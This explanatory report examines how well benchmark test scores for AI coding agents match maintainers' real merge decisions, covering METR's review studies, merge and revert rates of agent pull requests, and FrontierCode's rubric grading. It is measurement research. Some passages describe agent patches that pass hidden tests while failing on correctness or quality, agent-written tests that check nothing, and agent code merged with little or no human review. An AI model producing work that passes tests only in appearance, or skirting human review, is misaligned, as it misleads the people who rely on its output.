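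Some private tasks need human graders. In GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, an approach OpenAI describes as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

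Secrecy makes a benchmark's mistakes harder to find. Aggarwal and Hu could look for unfair tests only in the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. With a fully private benchmark, outsiders can't check any of the tests, so an overly narrow test could keep rejecting correct work for years. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, evaluators also have to send the tasks there and trust the developer not to train on them.

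Some benchmarks compromise by publishing some tasks and keeping similar ones private. MirrorCode keeps three of its 25 programs private, and FrontierCS 2 has more than 100 private tasks in addition to the 48 in its first results. If a model did much better on the public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, contamination would be a likely explanation. However, MirrorCode has too few private programs to detect anything but a very large difference.

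## What maintainers decide when they review patches that passed the tests

Someone has to read a patch that passes the tests to find out whether a responsible person would accept it. METR has twice compared test results with reviewers' judgments, first using its own staff as reviewers and then using maintainers of the projects.

### The 2025 pilot

In August 2025, METR tried this on 18 tasks from two large public projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis. Each had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The tasks came from a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by 20%. A follow-up, however, gave unreliable data, mainly because many developers refused to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

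An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' own tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed. They excluded runs in which the agent had found the original fix on GitHub. They looked for five types of failure, any one of which was enough to make a patch unmergeable:

| Type of failure | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
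|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The staff judged none of the 15 patches ready to merge. Every patch had at least three of the five types of failure, and a fifth of the patches had all five. Apart from core functionality, the failures were about as common among patches that passed the tests as among those that didn't. Only four patches passed, so a single patch changes that group's percentages by 25 points, but there is no sign that the passing patches had better documentation or tidier code.

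One task was to write a function that cuts up a string by visible characters, so that a family emoji made of several code points counts as one. The human version counts the characters with a function already in the library. The agent wrote its own helper to find every character boundary and added three input type checks. The task's tests mostly check what the function returns, so they don't detect this difference.

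The staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 patches mergeable, compared with 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. They estimated that each of those four would take at least 15 minutes. These estimates are rough, and the original developers didn't make them.

A more basic weakness of the pilot is that the reviewers read no human-written patches under the same conditions, so there is no way to tell how many of those they would have rejected. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and the agent had only basic tools.

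### Four maintainers and 95 tasks

METR dealt with several of these problems in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers by email: two from scikit-learn, one from pytest and one from Sphinx, a documentation generator. The three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, which Epoch AI had collected in earlier runs of five models. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests, and the other 31 had failed and served as a separate check. For its main results, METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

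METR also gave the maintainers the gold patches for 47 of the 95 tasks, chosen at random. It put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood at the time, so that maintainers could review it on GitHub as usual. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They saw the same task several times with different patches, and METR found no evidence that this made them stricter or more lenient.

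The maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. In the study's findings, "would not be merged" therefore means would not be merged without changes.

### A third of the gold patches failed too

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although the same projects had originally merged all of them. Most of the patches they rejected were close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the gold patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there.

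Reviewers also disagree on the narrower question of whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment by Le and colleagues in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch independently. All five agreed on 118 patches, or 62.4%. If every developer had the same independent chance of dissenting, that chance would be about 9%, and two developers would disagree about a patch 16% of the time. METR's maintainers departed from the original decision 32% of the time, twice as often. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that merge decisions are noisier than judgements of correctness, or that some of the 32% reflects a real change in standards.

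### The gap before and after the adjustment

On average, the models' hidden-test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their maintainer acceptance rates. Part of that gap comes from strict or inconsistent reviewing, since the maintainers also declined good human work. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the share of gold patches the maintainers accepted. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. The test scores stay the same because every gold patch passes the tests. After this adjustment, the average gap is 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7.

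The two gaps together imply an average test score of about 58%. Maintainers would then have accepted patches on about 23% of the tasks, or about 33% after the adjustment. That is roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR summarizes the result by saying that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

If the adjusted figures are right, about 67 of every 100 patches were unfit to merge, and 24 of those 67 passed the tests. The tests' false acceptance rate for merging would then be about 36%. Wang and colleagues' study, which examined only behaviour, implies a much lower rate of about 13%.

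### What the adjustment assumes

METR's adjustment treats the maintainers as the verifier and estimates the true share as (p − a)/(1 − a − r), where p is the share they accept. It sets their false rejection rate r to 0.32 and their false acceptance rate a to zero.

This requires that every gold patch deserve to be merged, so that each one declined is a reviewer's error. It also requires that maintainers never accept a bad patch and that they decline good AI patches at the same rate as good human ones.

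The adjusted scores are uncertain. Wang, Xu and He found that some of Verified's gold patches had introduced new bugs or only partly fixed the problem, so a maintainer could be right to decline one. Tired or hurried reviewers presumably let some bad patches through. METR warns that the maintainers may have recognised gold patches, which are already part of the projects, or guessed from the style that a patch was AI-written. Recognising gold patches would raise the baseline and make the adjusted scores too low, while flawed gold patches and overlooked faults make them too high.

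There is also ordinary sampling error. With 47 patches and an acceptance rate of 68%, the standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32/47), or 6.8 points, so the true baseline could lie anywhere between about 55% and 81%. METR's confidence intervals leave this out. A few variations show how much an acceptance rate of 34% depends on the baseline and the assumptions:

| Assumption | Adjusted score |
|---|---|
| METR's own: a baseline of 68% and no bad patch accepted | 50% |
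| The true baseline is 81% | 42% |
| The true baseline is 55% | 62% |
| The maintainers accept 5% of bad patches | 46% |
| One gold patch in ten is unfit, and the maintainers declined all of these | 45% |
| The maintainers would accept only 60% of good patches they don't recognise | 57% |

Any single adjusted score is therefore quite uncertain, but there is little doubt that a gap exists. Over the same range of baselines, the average gap runs from about 16 to 30 points. It would disappear only if the baseline were about 40%, far below anything the 47 patches suggest.

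METR also applied a more lenient standard that counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Before adjustment, this reduced the gap between test scores and maintainers' verdicts from 34.9 to 23.8 points. After adjustment, the results were similar to those under the original standard, so the finding doesn't depend on maintainers rejecting nearly finished patches over minor details.

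### Why the maintainers asked for changes

METR sorted the maintainers' reasons by seriousness. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The day-counting patch with forty pasted lines would belong in this category. Patches that fixed the issue but broke something else were more serious, and patches that didn't fix the issue properly were the most serious. In both of these cases, the code behaved incorrectly and the hidden tests missed it.

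The mix of problems in passing patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 tasks, compared with 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its merge rate was also higher, but so was its number of passing patches with faulty core functionality. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60 tasks, but its merge rate hardly rose because many patches had gone from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more tasks than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality.

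GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks, about as many as the two strongest Claude models, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker. A team comparing these models only by test scores would have missed that difference.

### Are merge rates improving?

If tests check only part of what maintainers want, models' test scores might rise faster than the share of their patches that maintainers would merge. METR fitted straight lines to the test scores and the adjusted merge rates by model release date. The test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

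The result also depends heavily on GPT-5. METR repeated the calculation with only the models that were the best available when they came out, which excluded GPT-5. The difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The average gap of 20.6 points remained.

Results for the separate projects vary as well:

| Project | Tasks | Average gap after adjustment | Test scores' extra gain per year |
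|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 32 | 18.3 points | −12.1 points |
| Sphinx | 44 | 23.3 points | 21.4 points |
| pytest | 19 | 43.1 points | 23.7 points |

In scikit-learn, merge rates appear to have risen faster than test scores, though the standard error is 10 points. The gap between test scores and merge rates is more than twice as large for pytest as for scikit-learn. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the table can't show whether the stricter standard was the project's or that maintainer's.

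METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which it succeeds half the time:

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
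| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests give a horizon about six or seven times as long as the maintainers' decisions do. The exact values are unreliable because most tasks in Verified are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate. The maintainers' column also seems to use their decisions without the adjustment. If they accept only 68% of good human patches, a 50% success rate is harder to reach than it looks. METR trusts the difference in level between the two columns but draws no firm conclusion about the trend.

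Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and argues that models had not improved at programming for over a year. The essay compares three descriptions of METR's merge rates: a gently rising line, a single step up around the end of 2024, and a constant. It leaves out one model at a time, fits each description to the other four, and checks how well the fit predicts the missing model's rate. The constant predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line.

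The square roots of these errors are about 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the three descriptions typically missed by similar amounts. Five data points are hardly enough to choose between them, and this kind of test tends to favour the simplest description when data are scarce. The constant had a smaller error than even the step described in the essay. The analysis does show that METR's data are no evidence of a steady rise in merge rates, but it doesn't rule one out.

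When *Are LLMs not getting better?* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that three of the five models studied were from Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet line, and that using only each company's flagship models might have shown a clearer trend. The reader added that many programmers had noticed a jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came out too late for the study.

The essay already addresses this objection, noting that people had reported such jumps throughout 2025 too and that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Sonnet 4.5. Nobody seems to have done so since. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research pieces that runs to 16 November 2026, includes no follow-up on newer models. The nearest substitute, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, grades newer models on whether a maintainer would merge their work. It uses different tasks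 and a different grading method, so its scores can't extend METR's series.

### Objections to the comparison

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get comments on a pull request that needs work and then revise it. The gold patches had already been through that process, so the maintainers were comparing the AI's first drafts with people's finished work. One LessWrong reader guessed that fewer than half of human pull requests to open-source projects would be accepted on the first pass. If so, a raw acceptance rate of 40% for AI patches that passed the tests might not be unusual.

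METR accepts most of this objection. It says that the study doesn't compare AI with people under equal conditions, and that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. Its claim is that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified, for example, doesn't mean that a model can resolve 60% of real issues without further help. The objection doesn't refute that claim, since the benchmark also gives agents only one attempt.

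The reviews also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on every pull request. METR couldn't run these on old copies of the projects, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them to do their best. Without the checks, a maintainer might miss a formatting error or be more suspicious of the code. The gold patches were reviewed the same way, so using them as the baseline corrects for some of this effect.

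Another departure from normal practice favoured the AI patches. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. In the pilot, all four passing patches lacked proper tests. Maintainers who required them would probably have accepted fewer of the AI patches, whereas the original gold patches came with tests.

Many of the issues were years old, and a project's standards can change in that time. That might explain why maintainers declined some of the gold patches, and it would affect AI patches too. METR adds that standards may change again as AI agents write and review more of the code.

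The study's most serious limit for a reader today is the age of its models. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and agents have since become much stronger. Newer agents could have closed much of the gap, particularly if developers trained them on code quality. The study shows that a large gap existed from mid-2024 to late 2025, but its size for current models is unknown.

No patch in the pilot was mergeable, but that result is not a useful starting point for a trend either. The pilot's human fixes changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study, and a reviewer has far more to object to in such a large patch.

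### One wrong rejection in 27, or flawed tests everywhere?

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would decline, for two reasons. OpenAI had screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes, and in METR's own check of 31 failing patches on 27 issues, the maintainers would have accepted a patch on only one issue (3.7%).

The first reason became doubtful shortly before the study came out, when OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 Verified tasks. At first sight, the two organisations contradict each other.

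METR's choice of three projects doesn't explain the difference. By Aggarwal and Hu's count, the tests require more than the issue states in 11 of the 44 Sphinx tasks, 8 of the 32 scikit-learn tasks and 3 of the 19 pytest tasks. That is 23% of the tasks in the three projects, the same share as in SWE-bench Verified as a whole.

The two checks counted different things, however. OpenAI asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch, and it chose tasks that its model o3 often failed. METR asked whether a maintainer would accept a particular patch that had failed. To be counted by METR, a patch had to fail an unfair test despite being correct, and then satisfy a maintainer who rejected most AI patches.

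Multiplying the probabilities of these conditions gives a rough estimate of how many failing patches METR's maintainers should have accepted. Suppose that 59% of the failing patches came from tasks with flawed tests, as in OpenAI's selection, and that 61% of those were correct, the upper limit suggested by Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests. If maintainers accepted 40% of the correct ones, as they did with passing patches, they would accept about 14% of all failing patches, or roughly four of the 27. If only 23% came from tasks with flawed tests, they would accept one or two.

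METR found one case in 27 patches, which fits the lower estimate well. Even if the true rate were 14%, a sample of that size would contain one case or none about 8% of the time. Taken at face value, the result is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 18%, but the sample was not random, since the patches came from a trial run and a later check.

The size of METR's gap depends on this assumption. The average gap after adjustment would fall from about 24 points to 22 if 3.7% of the failing patches were acceptable, and to about 13 if 18% were. Accounting for OpenAI's audit could therefore shrink the gap considerably without removing it. A larger check would need maintainers to review a random sample of failing patches, including enough from tasks whose tests auditors consider unfair.

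## What merge decisions in live projects show

The maintainers in METR's study reviewed patches in private copies of their projects, so nothing they accepted reached users. In a live project, the people who merge a pull request have to deal with the code afterward. Coding agents have opened hundreds of thousands of pull requests in public projects since 2025, and the people who merge or close them are making real decisions about whether to accept the code.

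### Finding the agents' pull requests

Most studies of these decisions use AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). They searched GitHub, which hosts public software projects, for requests opened by five agents. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and Cursor put their work on a branch (a separate line of changes) whose name starts with the agent's name, and Cognition's Devin opens requests from its own account. The researchers identified Anthropic's Claude Code by the words "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in the request's description.

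This search found 456,535 pull requests up to 22 June 2025. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) extended the collection to 932,791 requests up to 1 August 2025. The dataset also includes the reviews, comments and individual changes for 33,596 of these requests, from projects that more than 100 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked).

The search misses agent work that a developer submits without such a trace. *AgenTag* (2026) reports that at least 5% of the requests that AIDev labels as human disclose help from an agent. The problem is probably bigger in newer data. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 pull requests, from January 2025 to May 2026, that change infrastructure code, the files that specify which servers, networks and permissions a cloud service should set up. The researchers identified 10,779 requests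 as agent work from agents' accounts and labels. They then searched every commit (a saved set of changes) for signs such as an agent's email address, and found 27,842 more. Studies that look only at accounts and labels would count nearly all of those 27,842 as human.

### Merge rates by agent

Li and colleagues' first analysis covered 7,122 agent pull requests in projects with more than 500 stars, and about 6,600 human pull requests from the same projects. They calculated acceptance rates as the share of all requests that were merged, including requests still open in the total. Nearly 30% of Copilot's requests were still open, so its 38.2% rate partly depends on when data collection ended. If open requests are excluded, Copilot's rate rises to 54.3% and overtakes Devin's.

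Two later studies count only closed requests. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,156 requests from AIDev that were opened between December 2024 and July 2025 and had at least one review or comment from someone other than the creator. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 agent requests from 489 popular Python projects up to November 2025, and uses a statistical model to estimate each agent's chance of a merge in an average project.

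| | Li and colleagues, all requests | Li and colleagues, closed requests | Pinna and colleagues | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65.3% | 75.4% | 77.9% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 70.5% | 74.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 61.6% | 71.9% | 84.3% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 54.3% | 68.0% | 59.6% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 50.3% | 61.6% | 43.0% |
| People | 76.8% | 82.7% | not studied | about 85%, unadjusted |

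Devin comes last in all three columns that count only closed requests, but Claude Code moves from third place to first. Claude Code's rates are based on 101 to 219 requests, compared with thousands for Codex. The three studies also share much of their data, so they aren't independent evidence.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) gives a combined merge rate of 76.8% for 31,268 closed agent pull requests in AIDev and 82.8% for 6,135 human ones. Codex supplied about two thirds of the agent pull requests in AIDev's smaller, detailed set, so a combined rate mostly reflects Codex's results.

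Li and colleagues compare the agents' merge rates with the scores of over 70% that leading systems had reached on SWE-bench Verified, and see a large gap between benchmarks and real use. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the tasks were different and 100% isn't a realistic ceiling for merge rates. By the same count, people got only 76.8% of their own requests merged.

### Merge rates by type of change

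In Pinna and colleagues' sample, projects merged 84.0% of the agents' housekeeping changes and 82.1% of their documentation changes. The rate was 66.1% for new features, 66.0% for bug fixes, 61.5% for tests and 55.4% for performance improvements. Agents also did best against people on documentation in Li and colleagues' data, where projects merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation requests and 85.7% of Claude Code's, compared with 76.5% of the human ones. Reviewers may be less strict about documentation because a mistake in it rarely breaks a program.

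The clearest differences between agents were on bug fixes, where Codex reached 83.0%, Cursor 80.4% and Devin 45.6%. The gap on tests was wider, from 77.8% for Cursor to 33.3% for Claude Code, but both figures come from very few requests. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counted 3,225 bug fixes from the four agents other than Codex, of which projects had rejected 1,497 (46.4%). For most other types of change, the samples are too small to show whether the agents differ. Pinna and colleagues made 64 pairwise comparisons between agents, and only six differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, five of them on bug fixes.

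### How a better agent gets the lower merge rate

People choose which tasks to give an agent, and this choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose that agents A and B each open 100 pull requests. A gets mostly easy tasks and B mostly hard ones:

| | Easy tasks merged | Hard tasks merged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% of 90, or 81 | 50% of 10, or 5 | 86% |
| Agent B | 95% of 10, or 9.5 | 60% of 90, or 54 | 63.5% |

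B is better at both kinds of task, but its overall rate is 22.5 points lower, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to weight both agents' results by the same mix of tasks. With half easy and half hard tasks, A would score 70% and B 77.5%. With A's mix, A would score 86% and B 91.5%, and with B's mix, A would score 54% and B 63.5%. B leads with any shared mix, but the size of its lead depends on which mix the analyst chooses.

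The ranking of agents can depend on the type of task. Devin's overall merge rate in Pinna and colleagues' sample is 16 percentage points below Codex's, but projects merged 64.7% of Devin's pull requests for tests and 59.6% of Codex's. Differences between projects can also change the ranking. In the projects where Mazloomzadeh and colleagues could follow an agent over time, the raw merge rate was 90.7% for Codex and 79.1% for Claude Code. After the adjustment for projects, Claude Code was ahead by 84.3% to 73.5%, although that difference was not statistically significant.

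Researchers who study live projects can correct only for differences between tasks that someone recorded. A one-character correction and a repair to a rare timing fault both count as bug fixes, so an agent that gets more of the first kind will still look better. Benchmarks such as Cognition's FrontierCode avoid this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

### Comparisons within the same projects

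Barrak and colleagues found that projects merged 87.4% of the agent requests that came from developers' accounts and 78.9% of human requests. Within the same project, however, these agent requests were 4.0 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones. The overall rate was higher for agents because developers used them more in projects that merge a larger share of requests. Projects with these agent requests merged 86.2% of human requests, compared with 75.6% in other projects.

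For requests that openly came from an agent, the deficit within projects was 10.4 points. The type of change doesn't explain either deficit. In a smaller sample that limited the influence of very active projects, the deficits were 2.1 and 8.4 points, and adjusting for the type of change didn't change either.

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests from AIDev and found that the submitter's characteristics were the main factor in the outcome for both agent and human work. An experienced contributor with an agent may therefore do better than a newcomer without one, regardless of the agent's quality.

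To control for differences between contributors, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 pull requests made with Claude Code to 567 that the same people had made to the same projects without it. The Claude Code requests came from 157 projects and were opened between February and April 2025. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the others. The 7.2-point gap has a standard error of about two points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

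The matching has three weaknesses. The researchers dropped 176 Claude Code pull requests because the developers who submitted them had too little comparable work of their own, which probably removed some of the heaviest users. They also had to go back to April 2024 to find enough human requests. The two groups contained different work, with tests involved in 18.8% of a sample of the merged Claude Code requests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones.

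### What happens before the decision

A developer who runs an agent privately can discard a bad result before anyone else sees it. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that Copilot instead opens the pull request itself after a maintainer assigns it an issue. More of its failures therefore become public. Barrak and colleagues compared the two routes and found that projects merged 86.6% of requests in which a developer submitted Copilot's work and 70.3% of those that Copilot opened. The developers may have filtered or improved the work, or projects may have trusted a familiar name more. Projects merged nearly 90% of Claude Code's work by either route.

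People also edit agent work after the pull request is open. Projects merged 475 (83.8%) of the 567 Claude Code requests in Watanabe and colleagues' study. Of those 475, 261 had a single commit and so no visible revisions. That is 46% of all the Claude Code requests, compared with 53% for human requests. Almost half of the revised Claude Code requests needed a bug fix, 29.0% needed documentation changes and 23.4% needed code style changes. Claude Code helped with the revisions in 41.1% of cases.

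A benchmark grades an agent's first patch, while a merge depends on the final version produced by the agent and the people working with it. The merge rate is more relevant to a team that expects to revise the work, but it is a weaker measure of what an agent can do alone.

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Watanabe and colleagues examined the 92 Claude Code pull requests that projects closed without merging and found no explanation for 59 of them. Another 11 were closed because someone had solved the problem another way, five had been opened only to trigger automatic checks, and four were closed for technical faults. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

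The human baseline also counts as failures some pull requests that were never meant to be merged. Barrak and colleagues estimate that these make up 28.7% of rejected human pull requests, compared with 3.4% of rejected agent pull requests from developers' accounts. Removing them from both groups would raise the human merge rate more than the agent rate, widening the agents' deficit.

### Who reviews the agents' work

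An engineer at the car-hire firm could ask an agent to fix the day-counting function, then open the pull request and merge it a minute later. AIDev would record one success, the same as for a merged request that three maintainers had debated for a week.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the average project merged 34.5% of its agent requests and 30.5% of its human requests with no human review. Human reviews of agent work were less independent and involved less discussion between people. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found a much larger difference. After controlling for the size of the change and the popularity of the project, it found that the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower for agent requests. If people reviewed half of comparable human requests, they would review about 27% of agent requests.

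Other AI systems do much of the reviewing of agents' pull requests. In projects that receive pull requests from both agents and people, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71.1% of the ag
ents' requests had some recorded review. Of those reviews, 57.6% involved only AI agents and 8.1% involved only people. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were commands to an agent, compared with 1.6% of those on human requests.

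Someone may have read the code even when no review was recorded. Codex's successful pull requests were merged a median of 18 minutes after opening, compared with 3.9 hours for human ones. Li and colleagues note that this speed could mean that the changes were obviously good or that the review was superficial. The developer may also have checked the code before opening the request. At a fintech start-up described in *Who Approved This?* (2026), the records didn't show whether the engineers had read every changed line, so the researchers asked them.

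Review practices are also changing as the number of pull requests grows. The infrastructure projects in Barrak and colleagues' data received fewer than 100 agent requests a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) points out that some projects have responded by restricting outside contributions or turning pull requests off. Projects that turn them off disappear from the data. Others now review changes in conversations with an agent, which leaves no comments on the pull request, so the share of apparently unreviewed merges could rise even if people checked every change.

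Trends in merge rates are difficult to interpret. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each project's use of agents into four equal periods and found adjusted merge rates of 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7%, with no significant difference between any two. Agents could have improved while reviewers became stricter, or neither could have changed. Pinna and colleagues found a rise only for Devin, from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, even though people were giving it more new features to build. Either better models or more skilful users could explain the rise.

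### Reverted changes

If merging filtered out bad work perfectly, merged code from every agent would hold up equally well. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, tested this by following 26,283 merged requests for 90 days and looking for reverts, which are commits that undo earlier ones:

| | Merged requests | Share with a revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
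| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. Codex also had the highest merge rate in most of the earlier comparisons and Devin the lowest, so the two measures agree on which agents did best and worst. Merge rates may therefore reflect quality, but Codex may also have been given easier tasks, whose changes are more likely to be merged and less likely to need undoing.

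The measure is imprecise. Kraishan looked at the file that each request had changed most and searched the messages of later commits to that file for signs of a revert. This search picks up reverts of unrelated changes in files that many people edit, and it misses bad code that a developer rewrites without mentioning a revert. The groups also came from different sets of projects. All the human requests came from 810 projects, which supplied only 9,750 of the agent requests, so at least 8,000 of the Codex requests in the table must have come from projects with no human requests for comparison.

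### Later bugs and rewritten lines

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared how often 2,275 merged agent requests and 2,275 merged human requests from the same projects and periods introduced bugs. They searched for commits whose messages contained words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix", then used the SZZ algorithm to find the earlier commits that had introduced the lines each fix changed. In all four periods, a smaller share of the agent requests had introduced a bug, but the difference was significant only in the last period, and even then it was very small.

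SZZ finds only bugs that somebody has noticed and fixed. People have had less time to find bugs in recent changes, which may partly explain why the agents' bug rate fell in the later periods. This lag shouldn't bias the comparison with people much, since the human requests came from the same periods.

*Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged requests in 215 projects to measure how long they lasted before someone changed them. When each request had equal weight, an agent's line was about 17% less likely than a human's to be modified at any given time. The result depended on the agent, the merge date and the method of calculation, but agent code was not modified sooner than human code. Lines can survive because they are good, because the program rarely uses them or because developers avoid changing them.

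### Security faults and poor configuration

Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often indicate a security problem, such as a password written into the program. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of agent requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its requests were several times larger than the others, so each had more code in which a pattern could appear. A match doesn't prove that the code has a weakness an attacker could exploit.

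Merge decisions seem to depend little on these faults. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 security-related agent pull requests and found that projects merged many flawed ones and often rejected requests for other reasons, such as inactivity or missing tests. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agent pull requests that drew no discussion. Of these, 98.5% left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged, and the effect on security did not influence whether projects accepted them.

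Barrak and colleagues made the closest comparison between agent and human work. They paired 2,645 agent requests with human requests from the same project and about the same time, and checked both for six kinds of wasteful or fragile configuration, such as oversized servers or a single file that defines a whole system. At least one such problem appeared in 10.4% of the agent requests and 10.3% of the human ones. Among pairs in which the project had merged both requests, the figures were 8.9% and 8.8%, so reviewers apparently let most of these problems through in both agent and human code.

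## Turning a maintainer's judgement into a repeatable grader

The maintainers of a live project decide on each request only once. After they merge a fix to the day-counting function, nobody can submit a newer model's fix for the same fault and compare the two decisions. METR's study avoided this problem, but its maintainers had to read every patch, and they would have to read a new set to evaluate next year's models.

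Another approach is for the maintainer to write a rubric once for each task, listing the criteria for grading a patch and marking those a patch must meet to be merged. Programs and model judges then apply the rubric to every patch, including patches from models released later.

The main example is FrontierCode, which Cognition launched on 8 June 2026. More than 20 developers built its 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects that they help maintain. Unlike SWE-bench tasks, which each come from a single merged fix, some combine several pull requests and others start from an informal request. Each task took over 40 hours to build, which adds up to at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

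### Six ways to check a patch

FrontierCode combines six methods. Applied to the day-counting function, they might look like this:

| What the grader checks | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Hidden tests run on the patched program | 28 February to 1 March 2024 must give two days |
| Build, style and existing features | A command must finish without an error | The library must install and pass its formatting check |
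| The agent's own tests | They run on the old code, where they must fail | A new test that only uses dates in 2023 isn't enough |
| Scope | Limits on which files change and by how much | Only the date module and its tests may change |
| Behaviour, when many designs are valid | A model adapts the tests to the patch, and then they run | The test calls leap_year instead of is_leap |
| Code quality | A model judge compares the patch with a written criterion | The patch must use the library's existing leap-year rule |

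Running the agent's tests on the old code catches tests that check nothing. Inadequate tests were common in METR's pilot, and a benchmark that runs only its own hidden tests can't detect them. But a test can fail on the old code without ever checking a result. If the agent puts the leap-year rule in a new function and its test imports that function, the test will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there.

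The scope limits can name files that the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete. They can also cap the number of changed lines, the growth of the program or the number of files. Where a count is too crude, a model judge checks whether the change stays in the right place, such as inside a single function.

To remedy narrow tests, a model edits them, or sometimes the program, to fit the names and wording in the patch, and the tests then run as usual. Aggarwal and Hu loosened each test once for all patches, which let some bad patches through. Adapting the test to each patch can keep the requirement of two days in 2024 as strict as before. However, the model that edits the test has seen the patch and could mistake an error for a harmless difference. For example, if a patch returns the count as the text "2", somebody has to decide whether the test should accept it.

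### Blockers, weights and a score of zero

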